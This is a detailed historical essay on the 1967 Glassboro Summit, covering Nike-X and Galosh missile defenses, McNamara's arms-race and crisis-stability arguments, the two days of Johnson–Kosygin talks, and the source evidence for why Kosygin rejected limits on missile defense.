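# The 1967 Glassboro Summit and the Soviet Acceptance of Limits on Missile Defense

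## What was missile defense, and why did some strategists think it dangerous?

The Glassboro Summit was a meeting between US President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Johnson's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried there to convince Kosygin that defenses against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race, and that both governments should hold back from building them. Kosygin rejected this argument, but in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is based on it. How the Soviet government came to sign the treaty, and how far it changed its mind, matters to historians of the Cold War. It also matters to people who hope the American and Chinese governments might agree to limit advanced AI, and who wonder how long that kind of persuasion takes.

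An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. The main threat was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based rocket that sends its warhead above the atmosphere to fall on another continent.

### Radars and interceptors

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a top-secret paper of December 1966, describes the two layers of Nike-X, the American missile defense design of the mid-1960s. A long-range radar would detect incoming objects and compute their paths. Spartan, a three-stage missile, would then intercept them in space, at altitudes up to 280 nautical miles and more than 400 nautical miles from its launcher. With that range, about a dozen batteries could give the whole country some protection. Sprint, a short-range missile that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds,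 would target anything that got past Spartan and intercept it within 25 miles of the Sprint launcher.

Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so neither had to hit its target. An ordinary explosive would have had to go off impractically close. The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained the mechanics in a *Scientific American* article of March 1968, which a senator had reprinted in the Congressional Record (1968). Above the atmosphere, a large nuclear explosion does its damage with X-rays, which boil off the surface of a warhead's heat shield so fast that the recoil drives a shock wave through the structure. This works from miles away because there is no air to absorb the X-rays. Nearer the ground, a defender can use blast, or neutrons that pass through the casing and melt the fissile material inside. With X-rays and blast, the defender often cannot tell whether a shot has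 worked until seeing whether the warhead breaks up on the way down.

Nike-X was much better than Nike-Zeus, an earlier system that the Army had wanted to deploy in 1959 at an estimated cost of $13 to $14 billion. The Nike-Zeus radars turned mechanically and could follow few objects at once, while the Nike-X radars steered their beams electronically, which let them track many more. McNamara pointed out that if the Army had deployed Nike-Zeus, it would have had to tear out most of the system almost before it worked. But Nike-X was far from finished. Of six Sprint test flights by late 1966, one had succeeded, two had partly succeeded and three had failed, and Spartan was still being designed. McNamara worried more about the computers' programs, which had to provide in advance for everything an attacker might try, than about the computers.

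### Decoys and multiple warheads

An attacker could try to overwhelm a missile defense with decoys. In space, a metal-coated balloon travels just as a warhead does, and if it has the right shape it looks the same on radar. One missile can carry many such balloons. The atmosphere slows them more than the heavy warhead, so the defender can wait to tell them apart, but by then only Sprint can reach the warhead, and Sprint protects a small area. A defender who wants to cover the whole country with Spartan has to shoot at every object that might be a warhead. Garwin and Bethe estimated that a few large rockets could carry several hundred to several thousand light decoys, enough to exhaust such a defense before the real attack began.

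Chaff, fine wire cut to suit the radar's wavelength, was cheaper still, and they calculated that 100 million such wires would weigh only 200 kilograms. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could also cause blackout, leaving a region that radar cannot penetrate. The defender's own interceptors could cause this as easily as the attacker's warheads. McNamara admitted to Johnson that nobody knew how many such explosions the Soviet Union would need to blind the American radars.

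An attacker could also put several warheads on one missile. In the simplest version, the warheads scatter over a single target. In a MIRV, each warhead is aimed at a separate target. Garwin and Bethe stressed that the MIRV was really a weapon for destroying missile silos, since the simpler version works just as well for getting through a defense. Both add about equally to the number of warheads a defender must intercept. Garwin and Bethe noted that America's 54 Titan II missiles could carry 20 or more warheads each, so this small, aging part of the force could by itself have presented a defender with over 1,000 warheads.

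One of the defender's options was to explode an interceptor inside a cloud of decoy balloons, see what survived, and shoot at that. The attacker could respond by hiding small, dense decoys among the balloons. Nobody could settle by experiment which side would win, because the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

### What each side had in 1967

The United States was well ahead in offensive weapons and had no missile defense in service. Garwin and Bethe gave the following figures, taking the Soviet ones from the Pentagon's estimate for October 1967.

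| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | about 720 |
| Ballistic missiles on submarines | 656 | about 30 |
| Long-range bombers | nearly 700 | about 155 |

The Soviet numbers are uncertain. An earlier version of McNamara's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), gives 423 to 484 Soviet ICBMs and 121 to 133 submarine missiles for fiscal 1967. The ICBM estimate proved too low within a year, and American planners were apparently counting submarine missiles differently. The draft also gives 1,566 American warheads on ballistic missiles and 545 to 617 Soviet ones.

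The Soviet Union had started building missile defenses first. Its system around Moscow, which NATO called Galosh after the interceptor, used a large nuclear-armed missile that worked above the atmosphere, rather like Spartan. In December 1966 McNamara counted six complexes under active construction, with 16 launchers each, and expected the first to work in 1967 or early 1968. The Soviets originally planned eight complexes and 128 interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002); they had finished 64 interceptors by 1969–70. A second Soviet network, which the Americans called Tallinn, stretched across the northwest of the country. Some American analysts thought it could stop missiles, but most came to think it was for shooting down aircraft.

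On 18 September 1967, three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would deploy a light ABM system to defend against a possible Chinese attack. The government named it Sentinel and expected it to cost about $5 billion.

### The arms-race argument

McNamara's thinking began from assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a first strike. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. They recalled that officials defined unacceptable damage as the loss of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Systems Analysis Office estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet citizens and destroy 59 percent of industry, and that 200 would kill 21 percent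 of the population. Beyond that, each additional warhead would add less damage than the one before.

If both governments want this ability, a defense on one side creates a problem that the other will solve by building more missiles. This first argument concerns arms-race stability, a condition in which neither side has reason to build more weapons in response to the other.

A hypothetical example shows when offsetting a missile defense costs less than building one. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 warheads and the defender buys 500 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill. Assume that the defender fires each interceptor at a different warhead, that there are no decoys, and that damage depends only on how many warheads arrive. The defense stops 350 warheads and 650 get through. If the attacker then adds 350 warheads, the defender has no interceptors left to fire at them, and 1,000 arrive,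 as they would have without the defense. The attacker has spent less than the defender if a warhead, including its share of the missile, costs less than 500/350, or about 1.43, times as much as an interceptor. In general, the break-even ratio is one divided by the chance of a kill.

Decoys raise the break-even cost ratio in the attacker's favor. If every warhead has one perfect decoy, half the interceptors are wasted and the defense stops 175 warheads. The attacker then comes out ahead as long as a warhead and its decoy together cost less than 2.86 times as much as an interceptor. Better interceptors lower the ratio, but even if they never missed and the attacker used no decoys, the two sides would break even when a warhead and an interceptor cost the same.

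McNamara's memorandum compared two versions of Nike-X. Posture A, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted, put Spartans over the whole country and a thin Sprint defense around 25 cities, for $9.9 billion. Posture B defended 50 cities more heavily, for $19.4 billion. He thought the actual costs would be 50 to 100 percent higher. His analysts estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976, first assuming that the Soviets did not respond to the defense, and then assuming that they added 200 mobile missiles in response to Posture A or 650 in response to Posture B.

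| American deaths, in millions | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No ABM system | 100 | 80 |
| Posture A, no Soviet reply | 15 | 15 |
| Posture B, no Soviet reply | 10 | 5 |
| Posture A, with Soviet reply | 90 | 75 |
| Posture B, with Soviet reply | 75 | 70 |

Censors removed the estimates of Soviet deaths from the final memorandum, but the earlier draft put them at 65 million if the Soviet Union struck first and 70 million if the United States did, whatever the United States built. These figures count only deaths from blast and fallout, and McNamara warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack would change them greatly. They are also based on the assumption that the defenses on both sides work well.

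The top rows of the table support building a defense, and the bottom rows support going without one. McNamara thought it a "virtual certainty" that the Soviet Union would respond to an American defense, so he expected the outcomes in the bottom rows. Even in those rows, 25 million more Americans survive a Soviet first strike with Posture B than with no defense. He told Johnson that the reduction in deaths would not be meaningful, which is a judgment about deterrence and money that does not follow from the table's figures alone.

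His cost figures also favor offense less consistently than the argument's reputation suggests. If Soviet leaders thought that the power to kill 22 million Americans in retaliation was enough, they could offset an American defense for a quarter of what it cost. At 44 million they would have to match American spending dollar for dollar, and at 66 million they would pay $1.67 for every American dollar. Whether offense was cheaper therefore depended on how much destruction the attacker insisted on. It also depended on the method, because these ratios assume new mobile missiles, an expensive way to reply. The draft of early December describes a cheaper reply, putting MIRVs and decoys on the Soviet Union's existing large SS-9 missiles at "a fraction of the cost" of the American defense. By the draft's estimate, a Soviet first strike would then again kill about 90 million Americans under Posture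 A and 60 million under Posture B.

The better evidence that defenses provoke a reply came from the American side. The Pentagon had already decided to put MIRVs on its Minuteman missiles and speed up a new submarine missile, Poseidon, as a hedge against a full Soviet ABM system and Soviet MIRVs. The December draft projected a rise from 1,566 American missile warheads in fiscal 1967 to 6,931 in fiscal 1976, on slightly fewer missiles. The Soviet defense that prompted this covered one city and was not yet working. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records McNamara conceding to Johnson and the Joint Chiefs that "we have over-reacted". New weapons take years to build, so planners on each side arm against the defense they fear the other will have, which is usually larger than the one actually built. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon"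 in his September 1967 speech (Department of Defense, 1967).

### The crisis argument

The second argument is about crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Some strategists feared that defenses would weaken it.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and a first strike destroys 800 of the enemy's missiles before they can launch. A country's defense, if it has one, stops 150 warheads. The first strike neither damages the defense nor is weakened by it. The measure of harm is the number of warheads that arrive.

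| Warheads arriving on a country | No defenses | Both sides defended |
|---|---|---|
| It strikes first and takes the retaliation | 200 | 50 |
| It waits and takes a full attack | 1,000 | 850 |
| Difference | 800 | 800 |

Striking first spares a country 800 warheads with or without the defense, but the number that still land also matters. Two hundred large warheads are enough to meet the Pentagon's own standard for destroying the Soviet Union as a major power. Fifty would be the worst disaster in the country's history, but a government that believed war was coming anyway might persuade itself that it could survive them. The other government can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to fire early, before it loses its missiles. The defense is dangerous here because it works well against the few warheads left after a first strike and badly against a full attack.

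The example overstates what the attacker could do. Soviet missiles in 1967 were not accurate enough to destroy 800 silos with 1,000 single warheads, and McNamara thought the SS-11, the most numerous new type, nearly useless against silos. MIRVs would change that by letting one missile threaten several silos. Garwin and Bethe therefore listed a weapon that could disarm the enemy and an effective missile defense as separate threats to mutual deterrence, and thought the combination more worrying than either alone.

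McNamara's casualty table shows the same effect with official numbers. Before any Soviet response, Posture B cuts American deaths after an American first strike from 80 million to 5 million. McNamara expected Soviet planners to conclude from such a reduction that they had to build up their own forces, though he did not expect an American president to be tempted to strike first. In another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on strategic forces as a whole, he named fear of an American pre-emptive strike as one reason the Soviet Union might start a nuclear war.

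Yet the crisis argument was not the official American view in 1967. Harlan Cleveland, the US ambassador to NATO, told the allies in March that ABM systems on both sides "should not provide any temptation to strike first". Cleveland (1967) reported that in none of the Pentagon's many calculations could either country be confident of avoiding significant casualties, even with heavy spending on defense. He argued that more complicated forces would make leaders less sure of their calculations, and that uncertainty had so far made them cautious.

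That reply is strong as long as both sides keep large offensive forces, as Cleveland assumed they would. It is weaker for the years when one side has a defense and the other has not yet built the forces to counter it. Still, it means McNamara's case at Glassboro was mainly the argument about the arms race. The crisis argument had less official support, and it depended on weapons that could destroy missiles in their silos, which neither side had yet deployed.

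### The American case for defense

The Office of the Historian's *Summary* of the documents describes widespread agreement among senior officials in Washington that an ABM system could not protect the country completely. The Joint Chiefs argued that partial protection was worth having. At the meeting in Texas, their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, said that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives and that going without it would deny those people a chance.

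Wheeler also attacked the weakest part of McNamara's argument, the prediction of how the Soviet Union would respond. He said nobody could forecast that with confidence. He argued that a Soviet response would divert resources from other uses, and that a missile carrying several warheads has to carry smaller ones. Soviet planners could never be sure which of their warheads would get through, and he thought this doubt would itself deter them, since deterrence was "a state of mind" as well as a matter of technology. A defense might also stop a missile fired by accident.

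Donald Brennan, a strategist at a policy research center called the Hudson Institute, became the best-known civilian advocate of missile defense. He objected to assured destruction partly on moral grounds, arguing that a government should care more about keeping its own people alive than about guaranteeing deaths in the other country. He also argued that assured destruction would do nothing to protect people once deterrence had failed. He thought missile defense was compatible with arms control, because the two powers could limit their offensive missiles while letting their defenses grow.

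McNamara replied to Wheeler that a Soviet failure to respond was "inconceivable". If the United States struck first with a $10 billion missile defense in place, he said, 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans, and no Soviet government could accept that. An Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate had both concluded that the Soviet Union would have to react. Each country would spend $30 to $40 billion over two decades and end up where it had started. McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, added that Congress would never let a president defend 25 cities and leave out the rest, so the real choice was Posture B from the beginning.

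Later in the same meeting, the Air Force chief, General John McConnell, unintentionally supported McNamara's case. Arguing for a new American missile, he said that $2.5 million spent on offense could force the Soviet Union to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara remarked that he and Vance had been making the same point about ABM.

McNamara had the stronger argument about a heavy defense against the Soviet Union, though by less than he claimed. The Chiefs did not explain why a Soviet government that could afford to restore its deterrent would choose not to. They were right that, even by his numbers, a defense could save some lives, and right that the dispute depended on a forecast of Soviet behavior. Brennan's scheme would have avoided the need for that forecast only if both sides had first agreed to limit offensive missiles, and in 1967 they had not.

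McNamara said that missile defense could be more effective against a small force. A light system costing about $3.5 billion could cut American deaths from 5 million to none in a Chinese attack with 25 missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack with 75. This was the reasoning behind Sentinel. Garwin and Bethe doubted that even a Chinese attack could be stopped so effectively. China had not yet built its long-range missiles, and the American system was not secret, so Chinese engineers could fit the missiles with decoys from the start.

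The December memorandum ended with a request for authority to negotiate limits on ABM systems with the Soviet Union. Johnson's government approached Moscow in January 1967, and Moscow agreed to talks as long as they also covered offensive missiles. Cleveland warned the allies not to expect much. He said Soviet officials and scholars had been hearing the Western case against ABM for some years and had understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

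## What happened at Glassboro in June 1967?

### Why Johnson wanted talks

By the summer of 1967, an agreement with Moscow had become Johnson's best way out of a dispute within his government over missile defense. When McNamara and the Joint Chiefs argued over Nike-X in Texas the previous December, Johnson twice asked for a middle course, according to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*. McNamara thought one would be hard to find. He expected about a quarter of Congress to oppose an ABM system and about 40 percent to follow the senior senators who wanted it, which left 35 percent he might persuade. Congress had already voted $165 million for missile defense, but when McNamara asked members what they had in mind, they did not know. He warned Johnson that a president who refused to build a defense while the Soviet Union spent heavily to protect its people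 would face serious political trouble.

McNamara still advised against deployment, but he offered a fallback. The United States could build a limited system to protect its missile silos and to stop a Chinese attack, an accidental launch or a small Soviet attack meant as blackmail. Meanwhile it could find out whether the Soviet Union would negotiate a freeze. Johnson wondered aloud whether everyone in the room could agree on that.

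On 4 January 1967 President Johnson asked a group of scientists about missile defense. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, recorded the discussion in the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). The group included Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, and three of Hornig's predecessors: James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner. Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, also attended. All five opposed a heavy defense against Soviet missiles.

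Kistiakowsky said that such a defense would speed up the arms race until "all hope would be lost" for arms control. He thought a light system would do the same more slowly, because the pressure to expand it would be irresistible. He wanted a major diplomatic effort first to talk the Soviet Union out of its own program. Wiesner had spent much of his career working on defenses against aircraft and then missiles, and had concluded that the offense would always win. He noted that the Joint Chiefs had once opposed him when he argued for air defense. General Wheeler replied that those were different Joint Chiefs. York argued that a defense would save lives only if it were the last move in the arms race, and that it would not be.

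Killian and Hornig were more open to a light system, since both thought a first step toward one might help in negotiations. McNamara agreed that it might, but he called the case for a light system "marginal" and warned that the government would find it almost impossible to stop once it had started. He would not give Johnson his recommendation in front of the others. In Johnson's summary, the Chiefs wanted a full system, the scientists were opposed, and any system the country built should be the light one, which might help bring the Soviet Union to an agreement.

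Nobody could tell McNamara whether Moscow was interested in limiting missile defenses. Alfred Gruenther, a retired general who advised the government on arms control, was not optimistic. McNamara thought Soviet leaders had "an irrational bias towards defensive systems", and attributed the missiles around Moscow to an "almost theological desire" to protect the center of Russian life. If he was right, the figures on cost and casualties he had to offer were poorly suited to changing their minds.

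Washington had raised the subject with Moscow in 1964 and 1966 without result. This time Johnson went through Llewellyn Thompson, his ambassador in Moscow. Around March, Kosygin told Johnson he was ready for discussions, but none followed. Johnson was still waiting in June and holding back full development of an ABM system.

### How the Six-Day War brought Kosygin to New Jersey

Kosygin came to the United States because of the war in the Middle East, not to talk about missiles. On 5 June Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors, and within six days it had defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and occupied land belonging to all three. Moscow had armed Egypt and Syria, and their defeat embarrassed the Soviet government. The UN General Assembly met in emergency session at Soviet insistence, and Kosygin flew to New York on 17 June to demand that Israel withdraw.

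The historian Ronald Landa used government files for his account of the summit in the U.S. Department of State's *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective* (1983). He found that before Kosygin left Moscow, a Soviet embassy official told the Americans that his second purpose would be to see Johnson. The two sides had trouble agreeing on a place. Kosygin would not go to Washington, because the Arab governments would conclude that his UN appearance had been a pretext. Johnson did not want to lend weight to the UN session by going to New York. The Americans offered an Air Force base in New Jersey, but Soviet officials feared people would think the hosts were trying to impress Kosygin with "guns and rockets". New Jersey's governor then suggested the state college at Glassboro, about halfway between the two cities. Both sides accepted Glassboro on 22 June, and workers installed air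 conditioners in the college president's house overnight.

Johnson's advisers doubted that Kosygin had much power to bargain. The CIA and the State Department both thought he was losing ground to Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, expected only an exchange of standard positions, since several members of the party's ruling Politburo probably disliked the idea of a meeting while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. *Foreign Relations*, Time's report on the summit, stated that Kosygin apparently had permission to see Johnson only in New York and had to cable Moscow before he could leave the city. Since he needed approval even to meet Johnson elsewhere, he was unlikely to commit his government on missile defense at Glassboro.

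### The first day, 23 June

The two men met at 11:30 in the morning with only their interpreters present. Kosygin began by complaining that the Americans had gone back on an understanding reached at the start of the war over the hot line, the emergency link between the two capitals. Johnson denied it. He then used the Middle East to raise the subject of missiles. If nobody had armed the countries there, he said, they could not have fought, and for the same reason he wanted to explore limits on ABM systems and ICBMs. He added that an American ABM system would cost $40 or $50 billion that could go to peaceful uses.

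Johnson wanted something to announce that day. He reminded Kosygin of the promise of three months earlier, and said that even if they disagreed about ABMs, agreeing to talk would be a step in the right direction. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons caused much more of the world's tension than ABMs did, and that the Soviet Union was only keeping up with American military spending. Johnson said he had brought McNamara to meet Soviet military representatives, but Kosygin went back to the subject of Israel.

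At lunch with both delegations, Johnson asked McNamara to explain the American view. McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive nuclear weapons, according to *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, a summary by Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary, probably from early 1968. Kosygin objected to a ban on ABMs alone, but said he would agree if McNamara was willing to consider the whole arms race. McNamara said he was, and proposed that Thompson and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, take the matter further.

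Kosygin did not treat this as an agreement, though it looks close to one on paper. He had read or heard about a recent speech by McNamara and kept returning to it. As he understood the speech, McNamara wanted to stop building defensive weapons because they cost too much, and was content to see offensive weapons multiply. Kosygin called this a commercial approach. McNamara protested that this was not his position, with little effect.

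During lunch Kosygin had received a message from Hanoi. When he and Johnson were alone again, he told Johnson "in strictest confidence" that North Vietnam would negotiate if the United States stopped the bombing. He said Vietnam was the greatest problem they could settle that day. Johnson worried that five North Vietnamese divisions would attack American troops as soon as the bombing stopped, and said he would answer Kosygin on Sunday.

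Johnson then tried to repair the damage from lunch. He said that Kosygin had misunderstood McNamara, who was in fact restraining the American ABM program, and that the talks would cover offensive weapons too. Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by McNamara's remark that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. He said he would have to consult Moscow about holding a meeting on ABMs.

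That evening Johnson told a Democratic fundraising dinner in Los Angeles that he and Kosygin had reached no new agreements, "almost, but not quite". On the flight there he had told reporters that he had stared Kosygin down over a cup of coffee. His interpreter, the only other American in the room, did not remember any such moment.

### The second day, 25 June

On Sunday the delegations went straight to lunch. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meal, written by the interpreter William Krimer, shows Johnson pressing harder than before. Kosygin said he had to get home to present a three-year budget, and complained that everyone in Moscow wanted money for construction and development and went away feeling misunderstood. Johnson replied that he had tripled federal spending on health and education, from $8 billion to $24 billion a year, and would like to cut the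 military budget if the Soviet Union would do the same. He said the Soviet government had expressed willingness to discuss this and had then gone silent, and he asked when and where McNamara could meet its representatives.

Kosygin said that his government also wanted to spend less on arms, but that the United States was spending over $20 billion on the Vietnam War alone. Until the war ended, he said, the discussion could only be academic. Johnson then made a smaller request, saying that an agreement on ABMs would at least stop the two budgets from growing and that he had held back his own program to leave time for one. He asked again when and where McNamara could meet the Soviet side.

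Kosygin then repeated his complaint from Friday that the American proposals seemed to cover "defensive systems only". Johnson said again that they covered both offensive and defensive systems. Kosygin replied that if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, he was prepared to come back from Moscow himself with a team of experts. This was his most forthcoming statement about arms in the two days, but he took most of it back in the next sentence, saying he saw no true possibilities while the Vietnam War went on and the Middle East remained unsettled.

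Johnson and Kosygin spent another three and a half hours in private that afternoon. Johnson called the arms race the "controlling" issue and told Kosygin to name a time and place. Kosygin said that Johnson had raised arms first, whereas the Soviets believed Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. He did not name a time or place. Johnson gave him a confidential message for Hanoi, offering to stop the bombing if negotiations followed immediately. According to Landa, Johnson never received a reply.

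In a televised address that night, Johnson claimed "great progress" in reducing misunderstanding, particularly about arms. He also telephoned former president Dwight Eisenhower, and in the recording, *We Made a Little Progress There* (1967), Johnson talks mainly about Moscow's concern over the Six-Day War. He later said he had expected a meeting about ABMs within a month. The two governments did not open arms talks until November 1969.

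### Which day McNamara spoke

Accounts of Glassboro differ on when McNamara gave his talk on missile defense. The National Security Archive, a research organization that publishes declassified documents, has a photograph of McNamara, Kosygin and Johnson at lunch on 25 June. According to the caption, McNamara gave the talk at that lunch, to "a bemused Kosygin".

The talk almost certainly took place on 23 June. Read and Landa both put it at the first lunch, and so did Time within days of the event. On the afternoon of 23 June, Johnson told Kosygin that Kosygin had misunderstood McNamara at lunch, so McNamara must already have spoken. McNamara remembered the lunch as following a morning session, and the Office of the Historian's schedule shows one only on the first day. On 25 June, Kosygin arrived at 1:31 and lunch began at 1:50. Krimer listed McNamara among the guests at the second lunch but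 recorded no speech by him. The photograph may well be from 25 June, with a caption that mistakenly describes the first day's event.

Read's summary has the right date but contains errors of its own. In it, Kosygin objects on 25 June to discussing "weapons systems only", which makes little sense in a conversation about weapons. Krimer's original has "defensive systems only". The summary's passage on 23 June contains a similar error, with Kosygin asking what mankind would gain from banning ABMs while the two sides went on developing "defensive weapons". ABMs are defensive weapons, so Kosygin must have said "offensive". McNamara's reply, that he did not mean to limit defensive weapons only, confirms this.

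These slips matter more than most copying errors because both concern Kosygin's main complaint on both days, that the Americans wanted to limit defenses and leave offensive missiles alone. Read apparently wrote his summary after a National Security Council meeting in February 1968, where officials had discussed what Kosygin agreed to at Glassboro. Anyone who relied on the summary to learn what Kosygin had agreed to could have missed his condition.

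### Where "defense is moral" comes from

The best-known words from Glassboro are Kosygin's supposed outburst at lunch, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!" The quotation comes from McNamara's account in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview for a television series on the nuclear age. The Boston broadcaster GBH dates the interview to 28 March 1986, almost nineteen years after the lunch.

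By McNamara's account, Johnson was becoming frustrated with Kosygin and turned to him: "Bob, for God's sakes, you tell Kosygin what's wrong with their plan." Reasoning from assured destruction, McNamara said that if the Soviet Union built a defense, the United States would add offensive missiles until enough of them could get through, rather than build a defense of its own. To avoid this, he proposed agreeing that day to begin talks on a treaty banning ABM systems, and he hoped a treaty on offensive weapons would follow. Kosygin reddened, pounded the table, and was so emotional that he could barely speak.

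The four main accounts of the lunch compare as follows.

| Account | Date | What McNamara proposed | The Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | June 1967 | A freeze on ABM production by both sides | Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said the Soviet Union needed ABMs for protection against American missiles |
| Read | Probably early 1968 | Limits on offensive and defensive weapons | Kosygin would agree if talks covered both; he complained of a "commercial approach" |
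| Landa | 1983 | A cap on offensive and defensive weapons | Kosygin charged McNamara with a commercial approach to a moral problem |
| McNamara, in the GBH interview | 1986 | A treaty banning ABMs, with one on offensive weapons to follow | "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!" |

Read and Landa both describe the argument at lunch, but neither records the famous sentence. Landa's version comes closest. It was published inside the State Department three years before McNamara's interview, and it shows that Kosygin did raise a moral objection, so he probably said something close to what McNamara remembered. McNamara is the only source for the exact words, and because Kosygin was speaking Russian, McNamara could at best have remembered the interpreter's English.

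That memory may be unreliable. McNamara recalled that the purpose of the Glassboro meeting was to persuade the Soviets to start ABM negotiations, but Kosygin had come to discuss the Middle East, and Johnson also raised missiles. McNamara remembered perhaps twelve people at the table, while Krimer's list for the second lunch has twenty-one. The first lunch may have been smaller, but Dobrynin also remembered a large audience. McNamara was also making a point about 1986, when the Reagan administration was promoting missile defense. He went on to say that the Soviets had since changed their position and that Americans were now making Kosygin's mistake, an argument well suited to a short, quotable line from Kosygin.

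McNamara's account of the order of the proposed treaties, though, may be closer to what Kosygin heard. Time's reporters also understood the proposal as a freeze on ABMs. Johnson had spent much of the morning asking for talks on ABMs, and mentioned offensive missiles mostly when Kosygin objected. Kosygin may have misunderstood the American position, partly because of how the Americans presented it.

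The account of McNamara warning that the United States would respond to a Soviet defense with more offensive missiles also depends on his own recollection. Michael Krepon's *Robert S. McNamara, Arms Control Hero* quotes a similar speech to Kosygin but doesn't give its source. Read recorded only the appeal for limits. If McNamara did give the warning, it accurately described what the Pentagon was already doing, but it could easily have sounded like a threat across a lunch table.

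The argument Kosygin heard at the lunch, about how defenses affect offensive forces, was not new to him, though he may have rejected or misread it. He had arrived at Glassboro already angry about a speech in which McNamara compared the cost of the two, and he had been in contact with Johnson about ABM talks for months. This makes one account of the lunch harder to accept. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) described the Soviet leaders as "baffled" and thought it was doubtless the first time the party leadership had heard the argument in detail.

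### What Dobrynin told Thompson

Six weeks later, Thompson spoke with Dobrynin after a lunch in Moscow and reported the conversation to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in a letter dated 4 August 1967, now in the National Security Archive's collection. Thompson had told Dobrynin he was puzzled that Kosygin still thought the Americans wanted to limit only ABMs, and said the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage. He wondered whether Soviet leaders suspected Washington of wanting to leave them undefended against a Chinese nuclear attack. He said both countries faced that threat and the United States was quite prepared to discuss it. Dobrynin agreed about China, thought there had probably been some misunderstanding, and promised to raise the matter with Kosygin at the end of the month.

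Dobrynin then gave a personal opinion and asked Thompson not to quote him. He thought Johnson had made a mistake in having McNamara present his case in front of so many people, when he could have talked to Kosygin privately. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, whose private talk with Dobrynin had been much more convincing. Thompson added that the lunch had broken up before McNamara finished.

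Dobrynin's opinion is not conclusive, because a diplomat who hopes for talks has a motive to blame the setting for a failure rather than his premier. But it fits the guest list. The second lunch, the only one for which Krimer's list is at hand, included a KGB general and press officials from both sides. A Soviet premier whose standing at home was in doubt had little to gain by conceding a point on Soviet defenses in front of them. And Thompson's remark does not depend on Dobrynin. Whatever Kosygin rejected on 23 June was only part of the argument, and he heard it through an interpreter while waiting for news from Hanoi. His refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Soviet leaders would respond to the whole argument.

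Dobrynin also complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat was in no position to dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and concluded that there had been a long debate inside the Soviet government. If Thompson was right, Kosygin had no settled position to bring to Glassboro, and could not have given Johnson a date for talks even if McNamara had persuaded him.

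## Why did Kosygin reject the American argument?

Kosygin heard only part of McNamara's case at Glassboro, but he had answered the same argument at length four months earlier. On 6 February 1967 he arrived in London for a week of talks with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson. Wilson and his foreign secretary, George Brown, raised missile defense, and Kosygin's replies are the fullest known account of his reasons.

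The account reached Washington through a British diplomat, who showed the record of the conversation to Seymour Weiss, a State Department official. Weiss could not keep the record but could take notes, which are the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Kohler sent them to Rostow on 1 March, calling them the best and deepest insight the Americans had yet had into Soviet leaders' thinking on the subject. They are notes on a record of an interpreted conversation, so individual words may be inaccurate. But Weiss wrote them within three weeks of the talks and put much of the text in quotation marks, which makes them better evidence than McNamara's memory of Glassboro nineteen years later.

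### What Kosygin said in London

Brown asked the Soviet Union to consider a mutual understanding to halt ABM systems "before things went too far". He said that building them would get in the way of a complete nuclear test ban, smaller stockpiles and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kosygin answered that his government had made no final decision. He then described the American attitude as asking why anyone should build defenses when offensive weapons were cheaper, and called it "obscurantism and misanthropy".

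Brown replied that he was not recommending cheaper weapons. He was afraid that defenses would encourage people whose only answer was to build more missiles. Kosygin said he "fully understood" the view that one side's defenses stimulated the other to develop new offensive weapons, and added that defenses were costly. Later he said he understood the technicalities too. Near the end he said he did not want to develop ABM systems at all, but he still would not agree to stop.

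Kosygin understood the American prediction but never told the British that it was right. He did not dispute it either, although Brown and Wilson gave him several chances. He objected to what the Americans proposed to do about the arms race, so more explanation of the arms-race argument would probably not have changed his answer.

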